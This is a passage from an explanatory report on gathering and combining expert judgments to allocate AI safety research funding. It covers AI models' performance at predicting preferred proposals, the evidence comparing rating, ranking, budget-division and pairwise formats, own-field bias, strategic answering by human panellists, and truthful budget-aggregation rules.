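An AI model could answer all 5,460 comparisons of the 105 sub-areas without getting tired. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on their 92 pairs, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59 percent, Anthropic's newer Opus 5 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60 percent on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 at its highest, which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing.

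The models had two biases. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions told them to focus on its other merits. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of pairs written for different questions, but on only 31 percent of pairs written for the same one. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

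Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). In that setting, a bad idea soon produces a bad score and the model can try something else. Someone choosing between interpretability and alignment theory gets no such feedback and must also choose the problem itself.

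A low score on the 92 pairs doesn't prove that a model has poor judgment, because the test measures how well it predicts particular researchers' preferences, and a model could disagree with them and be right. But a funder couldn't tell whether it was right, so for now it is better to use a model's choices to prompt questions for the panel than to count them as extra votes. If the foundation does consult a model, it should present each pair in both orders, disregard any preference that changes with the order, and report the model's answers separately from the researchers'.

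## What happens when the same people answer in more than one format

Psychologists, health economists and grant agencies have compared formats, either by asking the same people twice or by randomly giving similar groups different forms. They judge the formats by four standards. Reliability means that a person gives the same answer again, or that different judges agree. Validity means that the answers match what they are supposed to measure. Discrimination means that the answers separate good options from slightly better ones. Effort is how much work the respondent has to do. A format can do well on one standard and badly on another. For example, a researcher who gives every agenda a 4 today and again next month is perfectly reliable, but the funder can't tell from those ratings which agendas the researcher thinks are better.

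### Rating against dividing points

Rating each option from 0 to 100 and dividing 100 points among them look like nearly the same task, since analysts can rescale the ratings to add up to 100. But in the experiments that Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997) report in *Judging Relative Importance*, the two methods produced very different weights. Doyle (1999), in *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, describes the difference as one of shape. When the answers are lined up from highest to lowest, ratings fall in nearly a straight line, while points fall steeply at first and then level off. These invented figures show what that could mean for the foundation's five agendas:

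| Place | Rating | Share from ratings | Share from points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 30% | 40% |
| Second | 75 | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 60 | 20% | 16% |
| Fourth | 45 | 15% | 11% |
| Fifth | 30 | 10% | 8% |

The order is the same, but the favourite gets $6 million from the ratings and $8 million from the points. Doyle found the same curve in problems that naturally involve a fixed sum, such as dividing a budget, so asking for dollars instead of points wouldn't remove it. The foundation's respondent is unusual because their budget fell in even steps of 10 percent.

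Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, had people weight a set of attributes on two occasions, then used each set of weights to choose among simulated options. The same option won both times in 88 percent of cases with ratings but only 74 percent with point allocation, so repeating the exercise would have changed the decision more than twice as often with points. People also preferred rating. However, a method can look more reliable just because it produces flatter weights, which could explain some of the difference. Someone who gives every attribute the same weight both times, for example, will always choose the same option.

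The starting point also affects how consistently people choose. In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), people who gave the most important attribute 100 and rated the others relative to it would have made the same choice 91 percent of the time. With plain rating, the figure was 87 percent. It was only 75 percent when people gave the least important attribute 10 and worked upwards, perhaps because a small change of mind about the weakest attribute changes its ratio to every other attribute.

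None of this shows which method is more accurate, because there are no correct weights to compare the answers with. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*, therefore used a task with right answers, judging the lengths of lines in bar charts. Individuals were more accurate, and agreed more with one another, when they rated the lines than when they divided 100 points among them. When the researchers combined individual answers into group estimates, the difference in accuracy disappeared. This gives a funder who consults one expert a reason to prefer ratings, but that reason may not apply to a funder who consults a panel. Correcting for the known bias of each method improved the ratings but not the point allocations, which suggests that budget answers may be hard to correct afterwards.

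### Averages agree better than individuals do

Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, asked 60 Dutch and Canadian students to weight 14 criteria for deciding which medical innovations a health system should pay for. Every student rated the criteria on a five-point scale and also used a second technique, assigned at random, with 15 students per technique. The table shows how closely the second set of weights correlated with the ratings (1 is a perfect match), first for the group's average weights and then within each person. The last column is the average gap between a person's highest and lowest weights, as a share of the total.

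| Second technique | Match of group averages | Match within a person | Highest minus lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst scaling | 0.97 | 0.66 | 7.6 points |
| Rating again, with criteria grouped | 0.83 | 0.53 | 6.4 points |
| Dividing 100 points | 0.83 | 0.50 | 10.0 points |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.78 | 0.45 | 15.6 points |
| Ranking | 0.71 | 0.43 | 11.0 points |

Van Til and colleagues conclude that the choice of technique makes little difference to a group's results but a considerable difference to an individual's. The second row of the table makes the claim about individuals less certain. Students who used the same rating scale both times, with the criteria merely arranged under headings on one occasion, had a match of only 0.53 between their two sets of answers. The figure for those who divided points was 0.50, and with 15 people per group the difference means very little.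 Much of the apparent effect of format may be ordinary inconsistency in how people judge 14 criteria they had not thought about before.

The paper also states that individuals' rankings of the criteria differed by 6 to 8 places between techniques. This can't be the average change, because reversing a list of 14 items moves them by an average of only 7 places. The correlations are a more reliable measure of how much the rankings differed.

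The finding about groups also has limits. Van Til and colleagues combined the weights with scores from an earlier study to calculate the overall value of a treatment, and got about 46 percent of the maximum with every technique. That figure is a weighted average of 14 scores, so moving some weight from one criterion to another barely changes it. But if the foundation turns the weights on agendas directly into grants, any change in the weights moves money between agendas.

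The students also gave more even weights when they ranked, divided points or compared pairs after using another technique than when they did so before it. Anyone testing two formats on the same panel should therefore randomise the order and treat each member's first answers as the better evidence of how well each format distinguishes between priorities.

### Choosing the format can create a disagreement

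A much larger experiment also found that group averages agree across formats. Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compares ratings and rankings of the qualities people want in children, using the 1980 General Social Survey, which interviewed a national sample of American adults. The details here come from *The Measurement of Values for Children*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, which analyses 973 parents. Interviewers randomly assigned each parent one of two forms. Some parents rated 13 qualities from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Others picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The two average orders correlated at 0.966, with honesty first and "acting like a child should" last in both.

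The qualities related to each other very differently in the two formats. In the rankings, qualities to do with self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, sat at the opposite end of a single scale from obedience and good manners. In the ratings, the two groups formed separate clusters that were positively correlated (0.68). A parent who wants a curious child therefore tends to care less about obedience according to the rankings, but more about it according to the ratings.

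Rankings push correlations between items down, as budget shares do, while ratings push them up because some parents call everything important. For the same reasons, a funder who wants to know whether people who favour interpretability are sceptical of alignment theory could get opposite answers from the two formats. Subtracting each person's average rating doesn't solve the problem, because each person's adjusted ratings then have to add up to zero, which again forces negative correlations.

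Researchers still dispute which format is more valid. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion explained 44 percent of the variation in the self-direction scale with rankings and 27 percent with ratings. *The Measurement of Values for Children* counts this in favour of rankings, on the assumption that such traits should predict a good measure of values. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argue in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid.

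### Numbers that come from the scale

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran an internet experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each person named three jobs they might take, chose two to five criteria such as salary, and scored the jobs on each criterion. They then weighted the criteria using five methods in random order. For 69 percent of people, the same job came first under all five methods, and for 56 percent, the full ranking of jobs was also the same.

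This is good agreement, but the design made it more likely. People scored the jobs only once, so the methods could differ only in the weights. The order of the criteria also accounted for most of the agreement. When the researchers calculated weights from each person's ranking alone, the winner matched that of most other methods 76 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 86 percent among those other methods.

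The weights depended heavily on the instructions. Among people with five criteria, the heaviest weight was on average 3.5 times the lightest when they gave the top criterion 100 and worked down, but 6.2 times when they gave the bottom criterion 10 and worked up. When starting from 100, 62 percent of people used only multiples of ten.

In the pairwise comparisons, people chose phrases such as "strongly more important", which the researchers converted to ratios. "Strongly" meant 5 times as important in one version and 2.33 times in another. People used most of the phrases about as often in both versions, so they seem to have responded to the words and ignored the numbers. But the average ratio between the top two criteria was nearly 4 in the first version and a little over 2 in the second. If the foundation offered its panel phrases like these, the size of interpretability's lead would depend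 on the foundation's own conversion table.

This also weakens one of the main findings of van Til and colleagues. They recommend pairwise comparison because it discriminated best between the criteria, but their students compared pairs on a scale that ran up to 9 in each direction and gave ratings on a scale with only five points. Van Til and colleagues accept that this explains part of the difference. A simple choice between two agendas doesn't have this problem, since the respondent gives no number.

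### When choosing beats scoring

If people scored options in their heads and then compared the scores, asking for the scores would always give at least as much information as asking for a choice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to say which item in a pair had the higher number. They then turned the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

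| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
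| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Choosing produced fewer errors in every task. It was also faster, partly because a pair needs one answer instead of two. The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between participants. Choosing reduced these by only five and two percentage points. Judging a research agenda is more like judging a tagline than judging the size of a circle, so a funder shouldn't expect an improvement as large as the one for distances between cities.

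A choice may be more accurate than a score, but it contains less information. Shah and colleagues worked out when the accuracy makes up for this. If respondents give n scores spread evenly over d options, and each score has random noise with variance σ², the average squared error for an option is

d × σ² ÷ n

With five agendas and 100 scores, each agenda gets 20 scores and the error is a twentieth of the noise in a single score. The error from choices shrinks at the same rate as the number of answers grows, so which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. The theory gives only a wide range for the error from choices, and even in the best case the upper limit is 80 times the equivalent formula for scores. It therefore can't show which method is better in most practical cases. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both methods on questions with known answers,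 then using choices if their noise is low enough.

A funder has no agendas with known answers to use in such a trial, so the nearest substitute is to measure how often researchers agree with each other under each format. The *TASTE* study of research proposals can't provide that comparison because it inferred its preferences from scores.

### Grant reviewers who score and then rank

Grant review is closer to the foundation's problem, because the judges are experts and the options are research. From 2014 to 2017, a government funder, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, ran a programme in which reviewers graded each application, then adjusted the resulting order and broke any ties. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analysed all 3,156 applications, measuring reliability as the share of variation that comes from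 differences between applications rather than between reviewers. In the first phase, which judged the applicant, reliability was 0.54 for ratings and 0.59 for rankings. In the second phase, which judged the research plans of the 1,096 applications that got through, it was 0.25 for ratings and 0.38 for rankings.

These figures describe a single reviewer. For the average of k reviewers, the standard formula is

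reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one. With five reviewers, the second-phase figures rise to 0.63 for ratings and 0.75 for rankings. The funder would need about nine reviewers' ratings to match five reviewers' rankings.

Some of that gain may come from the way Tamblyn and colleagues converted the ranks to percentiles, which removes the difference between generous and severe reviewers. Adjusting the ratings for each reviewer's average might have achieved some of the same improvement without asking reviewers to rank. Ranking did add new information by breaking ties, which affected about 30 percent of the reviewers' applications. However, reviewers always ranked after rating, so nobody knows how well they would have ranked without rating first.

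More agreement also doesn't mean better decisions. The researchers had no independent measure of an application's quality. Under both methods, early-career applicants did worse than their publication records would suggest, though not in every phase. Women received lower ratings than comparable men in the first phase. The gap in the rankings was smaller, and the data don't show whether it was real or due to chance.

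In *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*, Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues describe a similar test at the US agency. At the end of their meetings, 32 panels ranked their ten best applications, out of 836 in all. The rankings were often inconsistent with the scores the same reviewers had just given. Reviewers generally agreed on the best two or three applications and disagreed more further down. In a separate trial with 39 panels, the agency let reviewers add or subtract half a point from their final scores, which is a simple fix if ties are the only problem. This halved the number of ties, and 72 percent of reviewers recommended adopting it.

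A person's scores and ranks can disagree without either being a mistake. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A new approach to grant review assessments* that people may score two things against different reference groups. A researcher could give a theory proposal a 4 because it is good for theory and a robustness proposal a 3 because she has seen better robustness work, yet still prefer to fund the robustness proposal.

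Gallo and colleagues combined scores and lists from a 2020 biomedical panel, in which 12 reviewers scored 28 proposals and ten of them then listed the six they most wanted to fund. They used a statistical model to estimate a single underlying quality for each proposal from both kinds of answer. Based on the scores alone, there was a 99.7 percent chance that the leading proposal was the best. Adding the lists reduced this to 57.6 percent, because reviewers disagreed about the top three far more than their average scores suggested. But the same three proposals would have won either way if there had been money for three grants, which is about the historical success rate.

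Quadratic voting lets respondents score each option but limits how many high scores they can give. Each person gets a fixed number of credits, and casting v votes for an option uses v² credits. The foundation's respondent rated the agendas 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, which as votes would use 25 + 25 + 16 + 16 + 9 = 91 credits. If she has only 91, a sixth vote for interpretability needs another 11, which she could free up by taking one vote each from alignment theory and robustness. She can no longer give every agenda a top rating, but unlike in a budget, each extra vote for her favourite uses more credits than the last. The foundation would still need a rule to turn votes into dollars.

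### The 2024 EA Survey

The closest example about funding priorities is the 2024 EA Survey, which asked people involved in effective altruism both to rate causes and to divide resources among them. About 1,850 people rated how much each cause should receive, on five levels from no resources to top priority. They rated AI risks and global health highest. About 70 percent called each a top or near-top priority, with 35 percent choosing "top priority" for AI risks and 30 percent for global health. Biosecurity came next, with 15 percent choosing "top priority" and 47 percent choosing the level below. Animal welfare had more top ratings than biosecurity, at 21 percent, but a slightly lower average.

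Respondents also gave percentages to four broad groups. On average, they gave about 37 percent to near-term work for humans, 35 percent to work on the long-term future (including global catastrophes), and 24 percent to near-term work for animals. That leaves about 4 percent for everything else, although the published results also give this group 10 percent, which would bring the total to 106. The 10 percent might be an average over only those who gave the group something, but that is a guess.

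The two sets of answers are hard to compare directly because animal welfare had a budget category almost to itself, while AI risks and biosecurity shared one with several other causes. Some people may also have counted AI as a near-term problem, since many expect it to become dangerous within ten years. But people who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share to the long-term category as others did, which suggests that most people counted AI as long-term and that individuals answered fairly consistently.

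The three main shares look as if respondents tended to split the budget equally, but the averages combine two groups with opposite preferences. Respondents who were highly engaged in the movement gave 38.9 percent to the long-term category and 29.6 percent to near-term work for humans. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 percent, respectively. A few people gave everything to one category, and some gave nothing to a category.

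The 4 percent share for "everything else" provides a rough test of how strongly people were pulled toward an equal split. If they had started from 25 percent for each group and adjusted part of the way, the simple formula implies that the strength of the pull, p, averaged at most 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16, because even someone who wanted to give "everything else" nothing would have left it with 25p percent. But people may have ignored that category and split the money evenly between the other three. Counting how many individuals gave each of the three about a third would show whether they did.

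### What carries over to alignment research

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI safety researchers to different formats. Sempere's six participants valued the same grants in several ways, but he did not randomise them, and six people are too few to separate the effect of a format from the habits of whoever used it. The evidence therefore comes from other subjects:

| Standard | What did better | Main evidence | Reason for caution |
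|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability when a person repeats the task | Rating, over dividing points | Bottomley and colleagues | Flatter weights also make choices more stable |
| Agreement between judges | Ranking, over rating | Tamblyn and colleagues | Percentiles removed differences in generosity |
| Validity for individuals | Choosing, over scoring | Shah and colleagues | Right answers existed only for perception and knowledge |
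| Validity for individuals | Rating, over dividing points | Bottomley and Doyle | The task was judging lines |
| Validity for group averages | Rating and dividing points tied | Bottomley and Doyle | Errors may not cancel out among experts |
| Discrimination | Pairwise comparison, over rating | van Til and colleagues | The comparison scale had more points |
| Effort for each item | Choosing, over scoring | Shah and colleagues | The number of possible pairs grows quickly |

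Respondents' preferences among the formats are less clear. In the study by Bottomley and colleagues, people preferred rating to dividing points. But in the study by van Til and colleagues, 69 percent of the students who ranked criteria and divided points preferred that method to rating on a five-point scale. About three quarters preferred pairwise comparison to rating, and 87 percent liked best-worst scaling less than rating.

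The result most likely to hold for alignment research is that a panel's average ranking of the options doesn't depend much on the format. This held for students weighting medical criteria and for parents ranking honesty and obedience. The sizes of the gaps between options are much less reliable, because they changed with the structure of the task, the starting number and the wording of the scale. If interpretability comes first in both the ratings and the budgets, the foundation can be fairly confident that its panel favours interpretability, but much less confident that the panel wants to give it $8 million rather than $6 million.

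Even the average order is less reliable when specialists judge only their own fields, as in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, because a field can rank higher just by having more generous raters, whereas in most of these experiments everyone judged the same list. Averaging also cancels only independent errors. People judging the length of a line don't influence one another, but safety researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. If most of them overestimate the same agenda, it will rank too high in every format.

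The foundation could run the missing experiment itself by randomly asking half its panel to rate the five agendas and the other half to divide the budget, then asking everyone again a few weeks later. In the second round, half of each group would repeat the same format and the rest would switch. The experiment needs the people who repeat a format because they show how much answers change when the format doesn't. If the order of the agendas changes as much for them as for those who switch, the foundation's main problem is that its experts haven't made up their minds, which a better form won't fix.

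## Choosing respondents and limiting self-interested answers

The people who know most about interpretability usually work on it. They know which experiments failed, which groups could use another million dollars and how long results take. They may also apply for the funding being allocated, and even if they don't, a bigger field means more jobs for their students and more readers for their papers. A foundation that leaves them out loses what they know, but if it includes them, it can't be sure how much their answers reflect self-interest.

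Own-field bias is the tendency to judge one's own field differently from how an equally informed person with no stake in it would. It can arise without dishonesty, because people choose research they believe in and, after years of working on one agenda, have heard many more arguments for it than for other agendas.

### Whom to ask

Specialists can best judge what money would achieve within their own agenda, but few know all five agendas well enough to divide a budget. Generalists, who have worked on several agendas or managed people who do, are better at comparing them, though they know each in less detail and may have friends in those fields. Grantmakers at other funders know which agendas already have money, which helps them judge marginal value, but they have an interest in defending their past grants. Outsiders, such as machine-learning researchers with no safety funding, gain little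 from the result but may know an agenda only by its reputation.

The foundation could ask specialists what another million dollars would buy in their own agenda, circulate the answers, and then ask generalists and outsiders to divide the budget. Specialists could still exaggerate, but colleagues can more easily check a claim that two more engineers would finish a tool within a year than a rating of 5.

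A few experts per agenda are not enough. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than ordinary panel members, though they had expected these reviewers to agree more. They also calculated that an average score would need 8 to 14 reviewers, depending on the funder, to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". If the foundation's panel of 25 had five specialists for each agenda and they judged only their own, each agenda would have too few reviewers to meet that threshold.

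### Are reviewers kinder to their own field?

Two large studies of grant review seem to disagree about whether reviewers favor proposals close to their own expertise. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers and hid the applicants' names. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and the closest scored 1.1 points lower than the most distant on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws, and argue that the pattern doesn't fit self-interest.

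In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that reviewers on US National Institutes of Health committees were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), covers almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Each close permanent member in place of a less influential temporary one raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent. But committees with such members were better at picking out the applications whose research later earned many citations.

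Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, point out that the two studies measured different things. Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject and concealed the applicants' identities, whereas Li measured citations and studied the decisions of committees that knew who was applying. Gallo and colleagues analysed 1,450 reviews in which the reviewers could see the applicants' names, and those who rated themselves more expert still gave harsher scores. Perhaps reviewers are harsh about subjects they know and kind to people whose work they use, which would fit all three studies.

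Evidence on other kinds of closeness is mixed. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* found that panels at a UK research council tended to favour applicants who resembled their members. But *Peer review analysis investigating potential jurisdictional bias*, by the Australian medical research funder NHMRC, found no evidence that assessors favoured applicants from their own state or territory.

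None of these studies asked reviewers to rate whole fields, where favouritism could well be stronger. An interpretability researcher who rejects a weak proposal in their field may free up money for a better one, but giving the whole field a low rating may reduce funding for all their colleagues. Since the bias can go either way, the foundation can't remove it by subtracting a standard amount from specialists' scores.

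### How one person can move an average

Suppose nine people give an agenda 20 percent of the budget and a tenth wants it to have 30 percent. If the tenth answers honestly, the average is 21 percent. If the tenth reports 100 percent instead, the average is

(9 × 20 + 100) ÷ 10 = 28 percent

The exaggeration gives that agenda another $1.4 million of the foundation's $20 million and brings the result much closer to what the tenth person wanted.

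Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, worked out what happens when everyone tries to pull an average towards their own target. If the targets all differ, then in equilibrium, when nobody can do better by changing only their own answer, all but at most one person exaggerate as far as the rules allow.

For example, suppose five people are dividing money between interpretability and robustness, and want interpretability to get 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Honest answers would average 23 percent. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100, which average 30 percent, exactly what the fourth person wanted. The group also looks much more divided to the funder than it is. With five agendas, the theorem implies only that almost everyone allocates nothing to at least one agenda. Honest people do that too, so a zero isn't evidence that someone answered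 strategically.

Real respondents may be less calculating. In a trial where applicants for real grants reviewed one another, gaming did not appear to be widespread, according to Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025). However, the organisers had excluded outlying scores, which limits what a reviewer can gain by cheating. Manipulation was far more common in the ranking game in *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), where 53 of 55 participants manipulated their answers in every round and the other two in all but one. But the researchers had designed the game to elicit manipulation and told players in the early rounds whether their strategy was working.

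Li and colleagues note that many organisations knowingly accept the risk of gaming, because averages are easy to explain, give minorities a voice and can produce better estimates when people are honest. Dropping the single highest and single lowest answers before averaging offers some protection. In the example with ten people, it brings the result back to 20 percent. But if two of the ten report 100, one of those answers remains and the result is 30 percent.

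### Medians and truthful rules

In the same example, the median is 20 percent whether the tenth person reports 30 or 100. Someone above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number. But the medians for several agendas may not add up to the budget, and rescaling them brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose three researchers divide the money between interpretability, oversight and robustness as 40/60/0, 90/10/0 and 0/0/100. The medians are 40/10/0, which rescale to 80/20/0. If the first researcher reports 10/90/0 instead, the rescaled result is 50/50/0, much closer to the 40/60/0 they wanted.

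Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a family of rules for combining budgets that give nobody a reason to misreport and always produce a total of 100 percent. They assume that people judge a result by adding up the gaps between it and their ideal budget on every line.

Their independent markets rule adds invented answers, called phantoms, to the real ones. For n respondents, there are n + 1 phantoms, spaced evenly upwards from zero:

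0, t, 2t, 3t, …, n × t

For each agenda, the rule takes the median of the real answers and the phantoms, then adjusts t until the medians add up to 100. A lie can affect the result by changing a median directly or by changing t. Freeman and colleagues prove that the direct change can only move the result away from what the liar wants, and that the change in t can at most offset this.

This table applies the rules to one of their examples, with the foundation's agendas in place of their unnamed options:

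| | Interpretability | Oversight | Robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Second researcher | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Third researcher | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Average | 46.7% | 33.3% | 20% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |
| Independent markets | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Welfare-maximising rule | 45% | 45% | 10% | 100% |

Here t is 20, so the phantoms are 0, 20, 40 and 60. For interpretability, the median of the seven numbers (0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90) is 40. A board may find it easier to think of the rule as a vote in which each person can spend up to one credit on every agenda. The first researcher backs oversight and robustness, the second backs interpretability and oversight, and the third backs only interpretability. Interpretability and oversight therefore get two credits each and robustness gets one, which gives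 them 40, 40 and 20 percent.

The welfare-maximising rule belongs to the same family, but chooses the budget with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers, so it can ignore minorities. If 100 people want all the money to go to one option and 99 want it all to go to another, the first option gets everything. The independent markets rule would split the money in proportion to support, so almost evenly, but it can choose a budget that everyone thinks is worse than another. If two people answer 80/20/0 and 80/0/20, it returns 60/20/20, although both would prefer 80/10/10.

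A better rule can't avoid this trade-off entirely. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no rule can be truthful, split money in proportion to support when each respondent backs only one option, and always avoid results that everyone would agree to change. The paper proposes a new rule, UTILPROP, that has the first two properties. Measured by how much the final budget overlaps with each respondent's ideal, UTILPROP always satisfies respondents at least as well overall as the other known rules with both properties. With five agendas, the highest possible total overlap is at most about 1.6 times what UTILPROP achieves.

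*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the guarantee of truthfulness can fail if people don't judge the result by total distance, for example because they care more about a cut to one agenda than to another. The foundation also has to announce the rule before people answer, because they may exaggerate if they expect an average.

A truthful rule encourages people to report what they want, which may not be what they think would do the most good. A researcher who wants the whole budget to go to interpretability has no reason to hide that. Suppose ten of 25 panel members want this, and the other 15 are split into smaller groups that each want everything for their own agenda. Independent markets would give interpretability 40 percent, or $8 million, and the welfare-maximising rule would give it all $20 million. Both results depend on how many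 interpretability researchers the foundation invited.

### Gaming ratings and comparisons

In a rating exercise, respondents can give a 5 to everything they like and a 1 to everything that competes with it. One person who lowers a rival agenda from 4 to 1 reduces its average by 0.3 in a group of ten and by a full point in a group of three. In the conversion that Gekker and colleagues used, a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, so an insincere 5 is especially valuable.

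Respondents can game pairwise comparisons in subtler ways. Someone who works on alignment theory may think it ranks above robustness but below the other three agendas. If they answer "don't know" to the three pairs it would lose, its record in their answers improves from one win in four to one in one. A supporter of scalable oversight can also vote against interpretability, its main rival, in every pair, even when they think the other agenda is worse. The organisers can limit the first tactic by assigning pairs at random and checking whether the pairs people skip mostly include their own agenda. The second is harder to detect because the answers form a consistent ranking that someone else might sincerely hold.

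### Predicting what colleagues will say

Organisers can also ask respondents to predict how others will answer. In spring 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking how far they agreed with various statements and how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that the researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and that they predicted this ranking accurately.

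They were worse at predicting other opinions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. They wrongly thought the community saw safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. They also underestimated their colleagues' optimism about progress on alignment.

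If predictions for the foundation's agendas are similarly accurate, the panel at least knows which research is popular. That doesn't show the research is good, and people may be repeating what they think everyone believes. Predictions are more useful when they are wrong. For example, if a panel gives alignment theory 15 percent of the budget but predicts that it will get 5 percent, theory may have supporters who keep quiet because they think they are alone.

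Predictions are also easy to score, since the organisers soon learn what everyone answered. Some researchers have tried to reward people's own judgments as well, based on how they relate to their peers' judgments. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) tested such methods on students grading one another and found that some of the methods resisted strategic answers well, but others were consistently vulnerable.

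### Rules for running the panel

The foundation should define a conflict of interest before it sends out the form. The definition might cover anyone who earns a salary from an agenda, has applied for money for it or expects to apply within two years. Including everyone who has ever published on the subject would rule out most of the people worth asking. In the reviews that Gallo and colleagues studied, reviewers declared their conflicts and staff then checked for others, which is better than relying on declarations alone.

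Recusal, where people with a conflict of interest don't judge the agenda concerned, works better with budgets than with ratings. An interpretability researcher can divide money among the other four agendas while everyone else decides interpretability's share, so the researcher can take money from one rival only by giving it to another. With ratings, the researcher could still help interpretability by marking down all four rivals if the foundation later turned the scores into shares.

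The foundation could also split the agendas into two pools and have people judge only the pool that doesn't include their own work. Social Science Space reports that a similar arrangement for grant proposals seems to work best when the proposals resemble one another. For agendas as different as theory and robustness, the foundation would still need a neutral group to divide the money between the pools.

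Strict recusal can lead to worse choices. Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). As a compromise, insiders can explain the evidence, answer questions and give scores, but the main result should exclude their scores.

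The organisers should publish insiders' and outsiders' answers separately, because the combined average depends on how many insiders are on the panel. Suppose interpretability researchers give their own agenda an average of 40 percent and everyone else gives it 22 percent. With ten insiders on a panel of 25, the combined average is 29.2 percent. With five, it is 25.6 percent, a difference of $720,000. The gap between insiders and outsiders doesn't prove that the insiders are biased, since they may know something the others don't. If the gap would change a grant, the foundation should ask both groups for their reasons. It can also decide how much weight to give each adviser, as funders do in the S-process, a grantmaking method covered in the next section.

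Anonymity lets a junior researcher give nothing to the agenda of a powerful colleague or a possible future employer. At the National Institutes of Health, committee members vote anonymously, and Li found that the agency destroyed records of individual scores after each meeting. This protects reviewers but prevents anyone from checking whether they favoured their friends. The foundation could instead hide names from the public and the rest of the panel, while one administrator keeps a confidential record of who gave which answers and what conflicts they declared. Before publishing individual answers, it should remove details that could identify people, which in a small field may include a description as general as "senior theorist at a university".

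Finally, the organisers should publish the sampling frame (the list or description of everyone they could have invited) and report how many people from each agenda they invited and how many answered. Critics questioned who had attended the 2026 summit on existential risk, and only about one in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited took part. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, so nobody can calculate a response rate. It offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720, which implies that only 93 of the roughly 125 people in the sample were eligible. The company also says it favours neglected approaches, most of which would fall under theory, an unpopular category. Berg and colleagues disclosed this preference and published the anonymised data, so readers can take it into account.

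## Turning answers into funding amounts

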